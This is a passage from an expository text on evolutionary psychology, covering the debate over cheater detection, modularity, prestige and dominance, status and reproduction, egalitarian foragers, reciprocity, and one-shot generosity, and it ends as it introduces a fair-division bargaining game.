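| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |

The size of R.M.'s injury does not explain the result, because the other two patients had overlapping injuries and R.B. had lost more tissue. Nor does the difficulty of the puzzles, because uninjured people found the two kinds equally hard. R.M.'s family said he did not notice when people took advantage of him. His case is good evidence that the two kinds of reasoning depend on at least partly different processes, but it comes from one person, and Stone and colleagues had not found anyone with the reverse pattern. They also say that the test concerns whether the processes are separate in adults, whatever their origin. For example, a stroke can destroy someone's ability to read while sparing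 their speech, although nobody thinks selection built a mechanism for reading.

### Relevance instead of cheating

Sperber and colleagues argue that most people work out what the rule implies until they reach an implication that seems relevant enough, then choose the cards that bear on it, without reasoning about the cards themselves. "If there is an A, there is a 7" brings to mind cards with an A and a 7. A rule about filling the tank brings to mind a teenager who doesn't fill it, because the rule exists to forbid this. If they are right, people should also answer correctly when a rule has nothing to do with exchange, as long as the exception is easy to imagine and worth knowing about.

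Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe an experiment in which people played a journalist checking a prince's claims. The prince boasted that his country had no economic problems and said that anyone of working age had a job. Asked which records to check, 70% correctly chose the person of working age and the person without a job. Unemployment is a familiar idea, and it would embarrass the prince. When the prince said instead that anyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% chose correctly.

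Their other objection is that some of Cosmides' experiments asked directly about cheating, so people may have found cheats because they were told to look for them. Sperber and Girotto invented a trade in which tourists give islanders a can of tomato sauce and receive a bracelet. They asked 30 Italian students only whether everyone had respected the rule. None chose the two cards that could expose a cheat, and 63% chose the two that could reveal a completed trade. When they also asked another 30 students whether islanders had cheated any tourists, 57% chose the two cards that could expose a cheat. Such a direct question is easy to answer whatever the category. In another study, 68% could pick out possible cheats, but 73% could pick out possible gliders, and 91% could find members of a made-up category.

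People sometimes look for cheats without a prompt. When the trade was a mail-order cure for insomnia, 44% of participants chose to check both the customer who had paid and the customer who had received nothing. Sperber and Girotto conclude that exchange alone does not trigger a search for cheats, and that the hypothesis of a special mechanism "has in fact not yet been tested".

In 2000, Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied to the relevance account that a specialised system should override a general one when both could deal with a problem. Sperber and Girotto answer that people have to understand a story before they can recognise an exchange in it, and that understanding it already suggests which cards to choose. R.M. is better evidence for Cosmides and Tooby, because a general process of comprehension should have served him equally well for both kinds of rule. But R.M. also had trouble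 working out what other people think and feel. Perhaps he found it easier to imagine someone forgetting a gas mask than someone planning to cheat. If so, his injury affected a wider ability than cheater detection.

Both sides in this dispute accept evolution. Sperber and Girotto regard the comprehension process itself as an evolved specialisation. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, cite the dispute as an example of two explanations that share evolutionary assumptions but differ on what the mind does.

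### Lloyd's and Buller's criticisms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, and later David Buller in *Adapting Minds* (2005), offered a simpler explanation. The puzzle about the car might be easier just because people take its rule for granted and look for anyone who breaks it, whereas with the forgetful patients they have to check whether the claim itself is true. Cosmides and Tooby respond that people also took the rubbish law for granted, and only 44% succeeded.

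Sperber and Girotto's results suggest that both sides are partly right. They tested a law requiring convicted people to carry an identity card, which offers no benefit to anyone who obeys it, and 47% chose correctly. This is close to the 44% for the rubbish law, and both are above the usual 5% to 30% for descriptive rules. The samples and instructions differed, but people seem to find any duty easier to check than a description, and easier still when someone could gain an unearned benefit.

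Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, pointed to the more basic problem that the experiments showed which rules people handle well, but not whether they inherited or learned this ability. Cosmides argued that it was inherited, on the grounds that selection would have produced specialised mechanisms for important problems. Lloyd objected that this assumes what needs proving, since a general capacity for social learning might also have served our ancestors well. Primates acquire complicated social skills with little explicit instruction, so a skill may be learned even if nobody explicitly teaches it.

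Lloyd also doubted that exchange differed much from permission. Someone may donate blood only if they do not have HIV, but being free of HIV is not something they give in return. If any condition can count as what a person gives in an exchange, the two theories become hard to tell apart. Cosmides and Tooby reply that their theory requires someone to control a benefit and grant it only to people who meet a condition, but has never required those people to give anything up. The experiments with the volcanic rock support this distinction.

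Lloyd also objects that selection responds to real gains in fitness, whereas the theory refers to whatever people perceive as benefits. The earlier discussion of drives suggests that perceived benefits only need to have correlated with fitness on average, as food and help in illness probably did. But Lloyd argues that nobody had supplied evidence of this correlation, or shown that people who were better at detecting cheats left more descendants.

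Later studies addressed learning more directly. In one, British children heard that Carol must wear an apron if she rides her bicycle, and had to choose the picture in which she was being naughty. Among three- and four-year-olds, at least 72% of answers were correct for rules of this kind, compared with 40% for descriptive rules. The children also judged deliberate breaches much more harshly than accidental ones. Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave the puzzle to the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar chose cards that could expose a cheat as often as Harvard students did. The only difference was that the Shiwiar showed more interest in cards that could reveal generosity.

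These results make it unlikely that people learn to detect cheats from markets or schools. They could still learn it from family life, since children everywhere share, swap and quarrel from an early age. There is strong evidence that people in very different societies readily look for cheats when cheating matters. The evidence is weaker that they use a separate mechanism to do so, and weaker still that selection built that mechanism to detect cheats.

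### Untested stories about adaptation

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared many traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, but artists filled them with mosaics that suit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists treated almost every trait as something selection had produced directly, and mentioned other causes, such as constraints on how bodies develop, without taking them seriously.

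This is a fair objection to any explanation that ends with a plausible story, but it does not imply that adaptations are rare or impossible to study. Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that a guess about function is a useful way to start an investigation, and Lloyd thinks Gould and Lewontin could have agreed. Cosmides and Tooby did more than guess. They derived predictions in advance and tested them against ten by-product explanations. Lloyd objects that these tests compared theories of reasoning, and that in practice Cosmides and Tooby gave no weight to evolutionary causes other than selection. Researchers studying a drive should therefore say which other trait could have produced it as a by-product and what would follow if it had.

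### Whether the mind needs many modules

Evolutionary psychologists often describe the mind as hundreds or thousands of modules, each of which selection built for one kind of problem. They argue that specialised mechanisms would work better than general ones, and also that general ones could not solve the problems at all. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, argues that these evolutionary arguments do not support their view of the mind. Samuels offers an alternative, the library model, in which the mind has inherited bodies of knowledge about particular subjects but need not have a separate device to use each one, just as an ordinary computer can run a word processor and a game on the same hardware.

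Buller accepts that adult brains contain specialised circuits but thinks experience largely creates them, by strengthening some connections in a flexible cortex and eliminating others. On this view, selection built mainly the process that forms these circuits. Cosmides and Tooby reply that scientists know of no truly general learning process. Rats, for instance, learn to avoid a food that made them sick, but not to link sickness with a light or a sound. This shows that learning has inherited biases, but not how many mechanisms there are. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say not to expect a separate specialisation for every problem.

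According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, researchers started by assuming that each theory in evolutionary biology has a matching mechanism in the mind, and they can revise that assumption without giving up an evolutionary approach. Much of the dispute is also about how people think, and matters less for what they want. A person could use one general ability to pursue food, friends and safety. The economic models described earlier require several inherited wants, but not a separate reasoning device for each.

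### Matching present minds to ancestral ones

The philosopher Subrena Smith argued in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020) that evolutionary psychology faces a matching problem. To explain a present behaviour by past selection, researchers must show that a mechanism existed in prehistoric people, that selection favoured it for some task, that the present mechanism descends from it, and that it still has the same function. Minds do not fossilise, and a similar mechanism could arise in each generation through learning. Smith concludes that researchers cannot meet these conditions and that evolutionary psychology, as its leading advocates practise it, is impossible. Lloyd had earlier made a related point about cheater detection: even if the mechanism is real, its function may have changed.

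Nettle and Scott-Phillips suggest that evolutionary psychologists mainly want to know how minds work now, and use ideas about the past to decide what to look for. A prediction about the present can be correct even if it came from a mistaken idea about the Pleistocene. This justifies using such ideas to generate hypotheses, but it does not show that selection explains why people have a given psychological mechanism.

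That further claim needs evidence about descent, and some drives have more of it than others. Biologists infer that ancestral humans had hearts that pumped blood because related species have them and because the heart is so well suited to pumping. Hunger and parental care allow a similar inference, since other mammals share them and depend on some of the same brain regions. The inference is much less secure for anything that only humans do. Smith is right that good design alone cannot establish a history, but demanding the same certainty for every drive before accepting any seems too strict.

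### Culturally learned mechanisms

Cultural learning usually explains what people think about, such as recipes or gods. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that it also explains some of the ways they think. Reading is the clearest example, because writing is too recent for selection to have produced a mechanism for it, yet literate adults read automatically and use a specialised area of the brain. Heyes argues that children similarly learn from the people around them how to imitate, use language and understand other minds. In this account, the genetic inheritance is more modest, and includes a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

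In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes extends the argument to social rules. Many psychologists believe that people inherit mechanisms specialised for learning and enforcing norms. Heyes thinks that people inherit only general learning processes, which many species share, and that children build the specialised part, such as the ability to discuss and justify rules, through conversation. If that is right, a mechanism can be well suited to its task because cultures kept the versions that worked, so good design would no longer be evidence of selection on genes.

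Heyes's proposal weakens the evidence from the Shiwiar and from young children, because all of them grew up among people who exchange things and object to cheating. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether differences in how adults talk to children change the ability itself, and not only the rules children learn. The proposal is less of a challenge to claims about drives, because it concerns mechanisms of thought, and a sociable temperament is already a drive of sorts. Someone might inherit a liking for approval and still have to learn from others how to reason about fairness.

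### Grades of evidence

Claims that selection favoured a drive fall into four grades. A claim is speculative if it rests only on a story about how the drive would have helped our ancestors. It is suggestive if the drive also appears early in life and in societies with little contact, since learning or usefulness could often produce the same pattern. It is well supported if researchers have predicted specific, unexpected details from an ancestral problem that the main rival explanations do not predict. It is strong if independent kinds of evidence also agree, such as similar behaviour in related species and an identified mechanism in the brain.

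The evidence that a drive evolved for a purpose is strong for hunger and thirst, and nearly as strong for the response to crying infants. The kinship index is well supported, mainly because of how its two cues interact. The evidence for a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats falls between suggestive and well supported. Its advocates predicted many details correctly, but relevance theory can explain some of them. Finding a patient with the reverse of R.M.'s impairment would strengthen the case that the mechanism is separate, but not that people inherit it.

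Each grade applies to one claim, and there can be several claims about the same drive. For example, there may be strong evidence that people inherit a concern for how others treat them, but only speculation about which ancestral problem that concern solved.

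## Why people want status

People care a great deal about how others rank them, and researchers have proposed that this concern could have helped our ancestors solve two problems. One was how to divide food and mates without fighting each time. The other was how to learn from people who knew more. The first problem is much older, and many other animals face it too.

### Contests and rank

In 1973 George Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to animal fights. In the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of this work, two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove never fights. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of V, and two doves get half each on average. The table gives an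 animal's average gain in offspring.

| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If h is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk gains h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V on average and a dove gains (1 − h)V/2. Whichever type does better becomes more common, so the population settles where the two averages are equal:

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2

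This simplifies to V − hC = 0, so the stable share of hawks, h, is V/C when C is greater than V. If the prize is worth more than the harm from injury, hawks always do better and doves disappear.

With V at 2 and C at 8, a quarter of the animals are hawks and everyone averages 0.75. A population of only doves would average 1, but it would not last, because a single hawk among them would get 2 in every contest.

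Animals can avoid this waste if they can tell which of them is stronger. In *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, the chance that animal A beats animal B is

1/(1 + e^(−(x_A − x_B)/a))

where x is an animal's fighting ability, and a smaller value of a makes ability more decisive. If a is 1 and A is stronger by 1, A wins 73% of fights. Suppose that every animal plays hawk against weaker opponents and dove against stronger ones. B gets nothing by retreating, but by fighting it would lose 5.3 on average (0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 8). A gets 2 by standing firm and would get only 1 by sharing. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour, nobody gets hurt, and the average gain rises to 1.

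Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled the finding that any difference both animals can see, even one unrelated to strength, such as which of them arrived first, can settle a contest without a fight. But sizing up a rival takes time. *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* accounts for this delay by letting the rival start eating while the other animal decides.

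Animals that remember earlier contests can skip most of the assessment as well as most of the fighting. In the example where a quarter of the animals are hawks, two animals drawn at random would fight about six times in 100 meetings. If their first fight settles who yields from then on, they fight only once. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* reports that a group needs only a little information about opponents' strength, and relatively few fights, to form a linear hierarchy, in which the first animal outranks the second, the second outranks the third and so on. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, winning can also make an animal more likely to beat opponents it has never met, and losing can make it less likely to. These effects are common in animals but not universal.

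### Prestige as payment for learning

Researchers use the term "dominance" for rank that others yield to out of fear. People also defer to a fine violinist or an expert tracker who could not hurt them, and researchers call this kind of rank "prestige". In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained prestige as a product of learning.

One explanation for the desire for status starts from people's dependence on skills that nobody could invent alone. Once people learned mainly by copying, those who copied the most successful members of their group did better than those who copied at random. But learning a skill like arrow-making requires staying close to an expert for a long time, and experts have limited time. Learners therefore compete for access by offering praise, favours and deference. Experts gain from being sought after, so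 selection could favour both a desire for admiration and a readiness to admire. A novice doesn't need to think of this as an exchange, only to find the expert impressive and want to be near them.

Newcomers can also use deference to decide whom to learn from, by looking for the person everyone else is listening to. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored.

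If prestige evolved in this way, it should differ from dominance in several respects.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Why others yield | Fear of harm or loss | Respect for skill, knowledge or success |
| How others behave | Comply, keep watch and stay away when they can | Seek the person's company, imitate them and adopt their opinions |
| Whether others like the person | Usually not | Usually |
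| What brings rank | Being able to impose costs | Whatever skills the group values |
| Other species | Common | Little or no evidence |

The theory's weakest part is the claim that people defer in return for learning. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of rank in existing groups, but neither was related to how much people knew about their task. People may instead have deferred to those with a good general reputation or those who had helped them in other ways. Recent definitions of prestige allow for this. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025), a study of rural Colombian communities, describes prestige as deference that people give freely, typically to those able to provide benefits. Knowledge is only one such benefit, so a generous neighbour or a good mediator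 could earn prestige without teaching anyone.

### Fear and respect in groups of strangers

Psychologists long disagreed about whether adults can gain influence by intimidation. Some held that groups grant influence only to people who seem competent and generous, while others held that rank depends largely on threats and force. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether fear and respect could each bring influence within the same group.

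The researchers put 191 Canadian students into 36 groups of four to six strangers of the same sex. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her". Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses also watched recordings of the discussions and rated everyone's influence. The researchers measured each student's actual influence by how close the group's ranking was to that student's private ranking.

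| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, rated by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Liking, rated by outside observers | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated (r = 0.01), and each predicted influence when the researchers controlled for the other. Differences in how well liked people were did not explain the results. In a second experiment, 59 students wore an eye tracker while they watched two minutes of clips from the discussions. They looked at a person for about 2.1 seconds longer for each extra point on the seven-point dominance scale, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige, after the researchers controlled for how much the person spoke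 and where they sat.

The results count against both of the older views, but they are much stronger for reputation than for actual influence. Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the differences in how influential group members rated each other, but only 12% of the differences in how close the group's decision was to each student's private ranking. The second measure is also imperfect, because a student whose private ranking was typical would score well without persuading anyone. There was also little real fear in these groups, where the average dominance rating was 2.3 out of 7 and a bossy student could only be unpleasant for 20 minutes.

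Outside the laboratory, dominance and prestige often go together. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich point out that a formal position tends to bring dominance, and that frightening traits such as physical strength can also make someone a useful ally. No one has shown that the brain handles the two kinds of rank separately. The 2026 review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* found that almost no brain-imaging study distinguishes prestige (freely given deference) from rank in general, so the evidence for the distinction comes mainly from behaviour.

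### Whether status raised reproduction

Selection could have favoured a desire for status only if status helped people leave descendants. The best evidence comes from societies without widespread contraception, because contraception complicates the link between status and number of children in rich countries. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), a meta-analysis, combined 288 results from 46 studies. The measures of reproductive success ranged from the number of wives or affairs to the number of surviving children. Men with higher status did better on average, with a correlation of 0.19.

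Von Rueden and Jaeggi thought the link between men's status and their reproductive success might be weaker among foragers, who usually have little property and no permanent leaders, but they found that it was not.

| Main source of food | Results | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Gardening with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farming with ploughs or draught animals | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
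| Herding | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

The kind of status made no clear difference either. In societies that allow men several wives, physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence each had an estimated correlation of about 0.30 with the number of surviving children. But these estimates are averages over several statistical models, and models that ignored the kind of status were counted as finding no difference, which makes the four estimates look more alike than they should. The studies therefore don't show that the four kinds of status were equally useful.

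Marriage customs mattered more. In monogamous societies, the correlation between status and number of surviving children was 0.19, rather than 0.30. Status was also more closely related to how many children a man had than to whether they survived, which suggests that men benefited from status mainly by finding more partners, or more fertile ones.

A correlation of 0.19 between status and reproduction is small, accounting for less than 4% of the variation among men. If the number of surviving children had a standard deviation of 3, a man one standard deviation above average in status would have about 0.6 more children than average. The desire for status would have a smaller effect. If it had a correlation of 0.3 with status and affected reproduction only through status, its correlation with reproduction would be 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06. A man one standard deviation above average in desire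 would then have about 0.2 more children than average. Selection can act on differences of this size over hundreds of generations if some of the variation in desire is genetic and ambition does not harm reproduction more than it helps.

The studies also cannot fully separate status from its causes. Healthy men may both hunt better and father more children, whether or not anyone respects them for their hunting. Research on the Tsimane, who garden, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon, suggests how respect itself might help. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, men who would win a fight and men with wide influence both have supportive allies, more children within marriage and more affairs. But only the influential men lose fewer children and marry women who start having children earlier.

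In other primates, high-ranking males gain much more than high-ranking men do. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report a figure of 0.80 for the link between male rank and mating success, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The closest human figures, for wives and affairs, are 0.20 in polygynous societies and 0.13 in monogamous ones. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the gap exists because people depend more on each other for food, unite more easily against bullies and give women more choice of partner.

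Much less is known about women. In *Mother's social status is associated with child health in a horticulturalist population*, Alami, von Rueden and colleagues (2020) asked Tsimane villagers to arrange photographs of their neighbours by how much influence they had in community debates. They compared the rankings with the medical records of 142 children of 47 mothers. For each standard deviation increase in a mother's influence, her children were about a third of a standard deviation taller and heavier for their age, and their odds of having a common illness were about half as high. The analysis controlled for household income, schooling, the parents' height and weight, and the number of relatives nearby. However, the study covered only one village, and the researchers tested three kinds of status against seven measures of health, so a few of the associations could be due to chance.

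*Competition for Cooperation* found that hunter-gatherer women chosen by more campmates in a gift-giving game had more children for their age, although it sampled only 49 women. *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (2022) combined 444 results from 86 species and found that higher-ranking females generally reproduce more, but warned that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Selection could therefore have favoured a desire for status in both sexes, even if women gained more through their children's health and men through the number of their children.

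### Why want rank itself

Rank often brings its benefits long after the chance to gain it has passed. A person with no separate desire for rank could still pursue it whenever it helped to get food, partners or safety, but this delay makes that harder.

Suppose again that a meal is worth 2 and an injury is worth −8, and that two animals are equally strong. An animal that considers only the meal will expect to lose 3 by fighting, since (2 − 8)/2 = −3, and will give way. But if the winner can take the next 20 meals unopposed, the prize is worth 40 and fighting is worth (40 − 8)/2 = 16. An animal that could foresee all 20 meals would fight, and one that cannot will also fight if it values winning for its own sake at more than 6. Samuelson and Swinkels' model predicts this kind of correction, in which a taste makes up for poor judgement. It also fits the observation that animals fight hard while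 a hierarchy is forming and much less afterwards.

The benefits of prestige are even harder to foresee. A hunter who shares meat for years may get help during an illness or a feud, but someone who starts sharing only after falling ill has started too late. A person who enjoys being respected will build a reputation without having to predict which emergency will make it useful.

The desire must still depend on the odds of winning. An animal with a one in ten chance would lose 3.2 on average by fighting, even with all 20 meals at stake. It would need a one in six chance to break even. Selection should therefore favour animals that want rank but yield to much stronger rivals. People show both tendencies, but the argument establishes only that a desire for rank could have been useful. People might instead learn in childhood that respect brings good things, and pursue it for that reason.

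### Whether status is a basic drive

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) make the most thorough attempt to settle the question in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others, which is close to prestige and excludes rank based on fear. They set four tests for a fundamental motive. Going without status should harm people's well-being and health. The desire for it should lead people to act in many kinds of situation, should not derive from another motive, and should appear in people of every culture, age, sex and personality.

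Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria. People's self-esteem, happiness and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. People keep track of each other's rank, try to appear valuable, choose groups in which they will rank higher and react strongly to threats to their standing. The desire also seems to be more than a wish to belong, since people can feel accepted by a group and still want more respect from it.

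Some of these tests are weaker evidence than others. Poverty also makes people unhappy and ill, even though most people want money for what it buys. The effects of respect are especially hard to isolate because respect tends to go with wealth and power (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022). Nor is status linked to better health everywhere. High-status Tsimane men have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and fewer respiratory illnesses, but *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* found no such advantage among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and *Status does not predict stress* found the same for Hadza women.

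People earn respect in different ways depending on what those around them need. Anthropologists have described people in small mobile societies gaining prestige through hunting, oratory, fighting and shamanic knowledge, and the "Big Men" of Melanesia gaining it by organising production and sharing the surplus. Tsimane men now also gain it through skills that are useful in town, such as dealing with markets. Among Tsimane women, respect may depend more on raising children, preparing food and knowing folk medicine. This variation is consistent with people inheriting a desire for respect and learning how to satisfy it. But it is only suggestive, because respect is useful everywhere, and people might want it only for what it brings them. Evidence that people give up money or comfort for respect that can bring them nothing else would be stronger.

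A different challenge is that people do want status for its own sake, but the desire comes from something simpler. If Byrnes is right that the brain treats the approval of admired people as a reward, that reward would explain much of status-seeking without a separate drive for status. This explanation would also avoid Turner's objection that genes cannot build a direct response to high status. Anderson and colleagues' evidence on belonging does not rule it out, because being accepted is not the same as being admired.

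A desire for approval explains why people seek prestige better than it explains why they seek dominance. The more intimidating students in Cheng and colleagues' study gained influence without being liked, and some people seem content to be feared. Approval also differs from rank, since ten colleagues can all be praised but only one can be the most respected. An experiment could test whether people care about rank itself by keeping the praise a person receives constant while a rival receives more. If the person minds only when they expect to lose approval as a result, a desire for approval may be enough to explain the desire for status. If they mind even when they expect to lose nothing, something in the brain is probably tracking relative position.

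Whether the desire for status is basic depends partly on whether "basic" means innate or wanted for its own sake. People may want status for its own sake even if each of them learned to want it from an innate liking for approval, much as an adult can come to love a grandmother's kitchen for itself.

### Egalitarian foragers

Many foragers have no chiefs and little inequality, which may seem odd if humans inherit a desire for rank. The Hadza, for example, discourage both men and women from seeking status. Some researchers have inferred from such societies that equality is the natural human condition and that hierarchy came with farming.

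The anthropologist Christopher Boehm offered another interpretation, most fully in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He argued that people inherit both a tendency to dominate and a resentment of being dominated. In a small band, those who resent a bully outnumber the bully and can act together. They begin with gossip and ridicule, move on to ignoring orders or driving the bully out, and in extreme cases kill. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates anyone who tries to control it. On this account, equality takes continual effort, which suggests that some people want to rise above the others.

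The Hawk–Dove game gives a rough idea of how coalitions discourage bullying. Hawks take food from others but risk injury. If the food adds 2 units of fitness and an injury from one opponent removes 8, the stable share of hawks is a quarter. If the victims retaliate together and the injury removes 40, the share drops to one in 20. The game was not designed for coalitions, but it clearly indicates that bullying is less rewarding, relative to being useful to others, where people can unite.

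Boehm's argument has a gap, because a group would need the same sanctions even if only a few of its members were ambitious. Evidence on reproduction helps fill that gap by suggesting that even in egalitarian societies most men had something to gain from respect. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka of Central Africa, who have little wealth to compete over, men with more than one wife had more living children for their age, and men whom others favoured in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives. Hadza men with better reputations as hunters have younger wives. But among the Batek of Malaysia, neither success in finding food nor readiness to share it predicted how many children people had.

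Past foragers may also have been less equal than the ones anthropologists have studied. In *On the evolution of the human capacity for inequality and\or egalitarianism*, Ames questions the common assumption that small groups are egalitarian by default. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America lived in permanent settlements under chiefs, and in parts of Australia older men held power and had many wives. If ancestral groups varied this much, selection would have favoured people who could adjust how they sought rank to what their group tolerated. They would have pressed their advantage in some groups, and shared meat and played down their success in others.

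## Why people care about fairness and justice

The word "justice" covers at least four concerns. People want favours returned, wrongdoers punished, the same rules applied to everyone, and joint gains divided fairly. When a hunter shares meat, for example, his campmates notice who gets the largest piece. The four concerns can conflict. An employer who hires a friend in return for past help repays a favour but doesn't apply the same rules to every applicant. The concerns may also have different origins, with better evidence for some than for others.

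### Returning favours

Hamilton's rule implies that natural selection favors helping a non-relative only if the helper benefits in the long run. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that this benefit could come from being helped in return, and he called this kind of helping reciprocal altruism.

Suppose that two unrelated people meet repeatedly. At each meeting, each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. On average they will meet 1/(1 − w) times. If both play tit for tat, which means helping at first and then copying whatever the other did last time, each will gain b − c per meeting. Someone who never helps will get b from such a partner once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is therefore better if

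(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w > c/b

Reciprocal helping can evolve if the chance of meeting again, w, exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, lists this condition beside Hamilton's rule, which has the same form with relatedness in place of w. If helping takes one unit from the helper and gives three to the recipient, w must exceed one in three. If w is 0.9, a pair will meet ten times on average, and a reciprocator paired with another reciprocator will gain 20 units, while a cheat paired with a reciprocator will gain 3.

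The condition shows that reciprocity can last, but not how it starts. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 to every new partner and gains nothing. With the same numbers, reciprocators do better than cheats only when they make up more than one in 18 of the population. Reciprocity might have started among relatives who already helped each other for other reasons.

Trivers proposed that several emotions evolved to manage these exchanges. Gratitude makes people want to repay a favour, especially if it was large or required a large sacrifice from the giver. Guilt leads someone who has failed to repay to make amends before the partner gives up on them. Anger stops people from continuing to help a cheat, and may also push the cheat to behave better, as in the earlier account of anger and welfare trade-offs. Sympathy directs help to people in serious need, for whom a given sacrifice does the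 most good. Most of these emotions would be just as useful among relatives, so their existence alone only suggests that they evolved for reciprocity. The research on cheater detection tested more specific predictions, with mixed results.

### Generosity in a single encounter

People give to strangers they do not expect to meet again. In laboratory games, many share money with an anonymous partner even when the experimenter has told them that they will play only once. Reciprocity seems unable to explain this, since there is no chance that the two will play again.

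Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, point out that nobody deciding whether to help someone can be certain the two will never meet again. A traveller far from home will probably never again see a stranger they meet there, but they might. Helping someone who never returns wastes one favour, while refusing someone who does return can lose a whole series of exchanges.

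If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, refusing a helpful partner yields 3 units instead of 2 in a single encounter. If that encounter is the first of ten, refusing yields 3 instead of 20. Refusing risks losing 17 units to gain 1, so helping yields more on average whenever the chance of a repeated relationship exceeds one in 18, or about 6%. If relationships last only five rounds, the chance must exceed one in eight.

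Delton and colleagues tested this idea by simulating populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. The computer paired the agents at random and made some encounters one-shot and others repeated. Each agent saw an imperfect clue about which kind it faced and made the best guess the clue allowed. The agents inherited a probability of cooperating when they believed an encounter was one-shot. This probability started near zero, which game theorists would usually consider ideal, and could then evolve.

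In one set of runs, half of the encounters were one-shot, and agents that believed they were in a one-shot encounter were wrong 16% of the time. They evolved to cooperate despite that belief in 87% of cases when repeated relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96% when they averaged ten. When clearer clues cut the error rate to 7%, they still cooperated in 47% of cases when relationships averaged ten rounds.

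In other simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to form a belief could evolve. They came to need very strong evidence before concluding that an encounter was one-shot. As a result, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters and refused to cooperate in only 1% of repeated ones. Selection could therefore produce generosity by changing either the agents' motives or how readily they believed that an encounter was one-shot.

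The result depends on assumptions about repeated encounters. If benefits are small and relationships short, agents evolve to refuse cooperation. The effect would also be weaker if partners forgave an initial refusal, because agents would then lose less by refusing. Zefferman objected in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* that cooperation is only one of many patterns that can persist in a repeated game, so people would do better to learn the local norms than to cooperate automatically. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that Zefferman's work had independently replicated their finding. The two positions are partly compatible, since selection could favour both a generous first move where people generally reciprocate and a readiness to learn whether they do.

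Our ancestors probably found it hard to tell when they would meet someone only once. They travelled on foot and lived in small populations, and Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013) argue in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again* that a chance meeting is evidence that another may follow. This explains why people might be generous to a stranger, but not why they think half is the right amount to offer.

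### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied fair division with a simple bargaining game. Two people have a cake, and neither has a better claim to it. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Self-interest does not single out an equal split, because someone who expects the other person to demand 90% can do no better than demand 10%.

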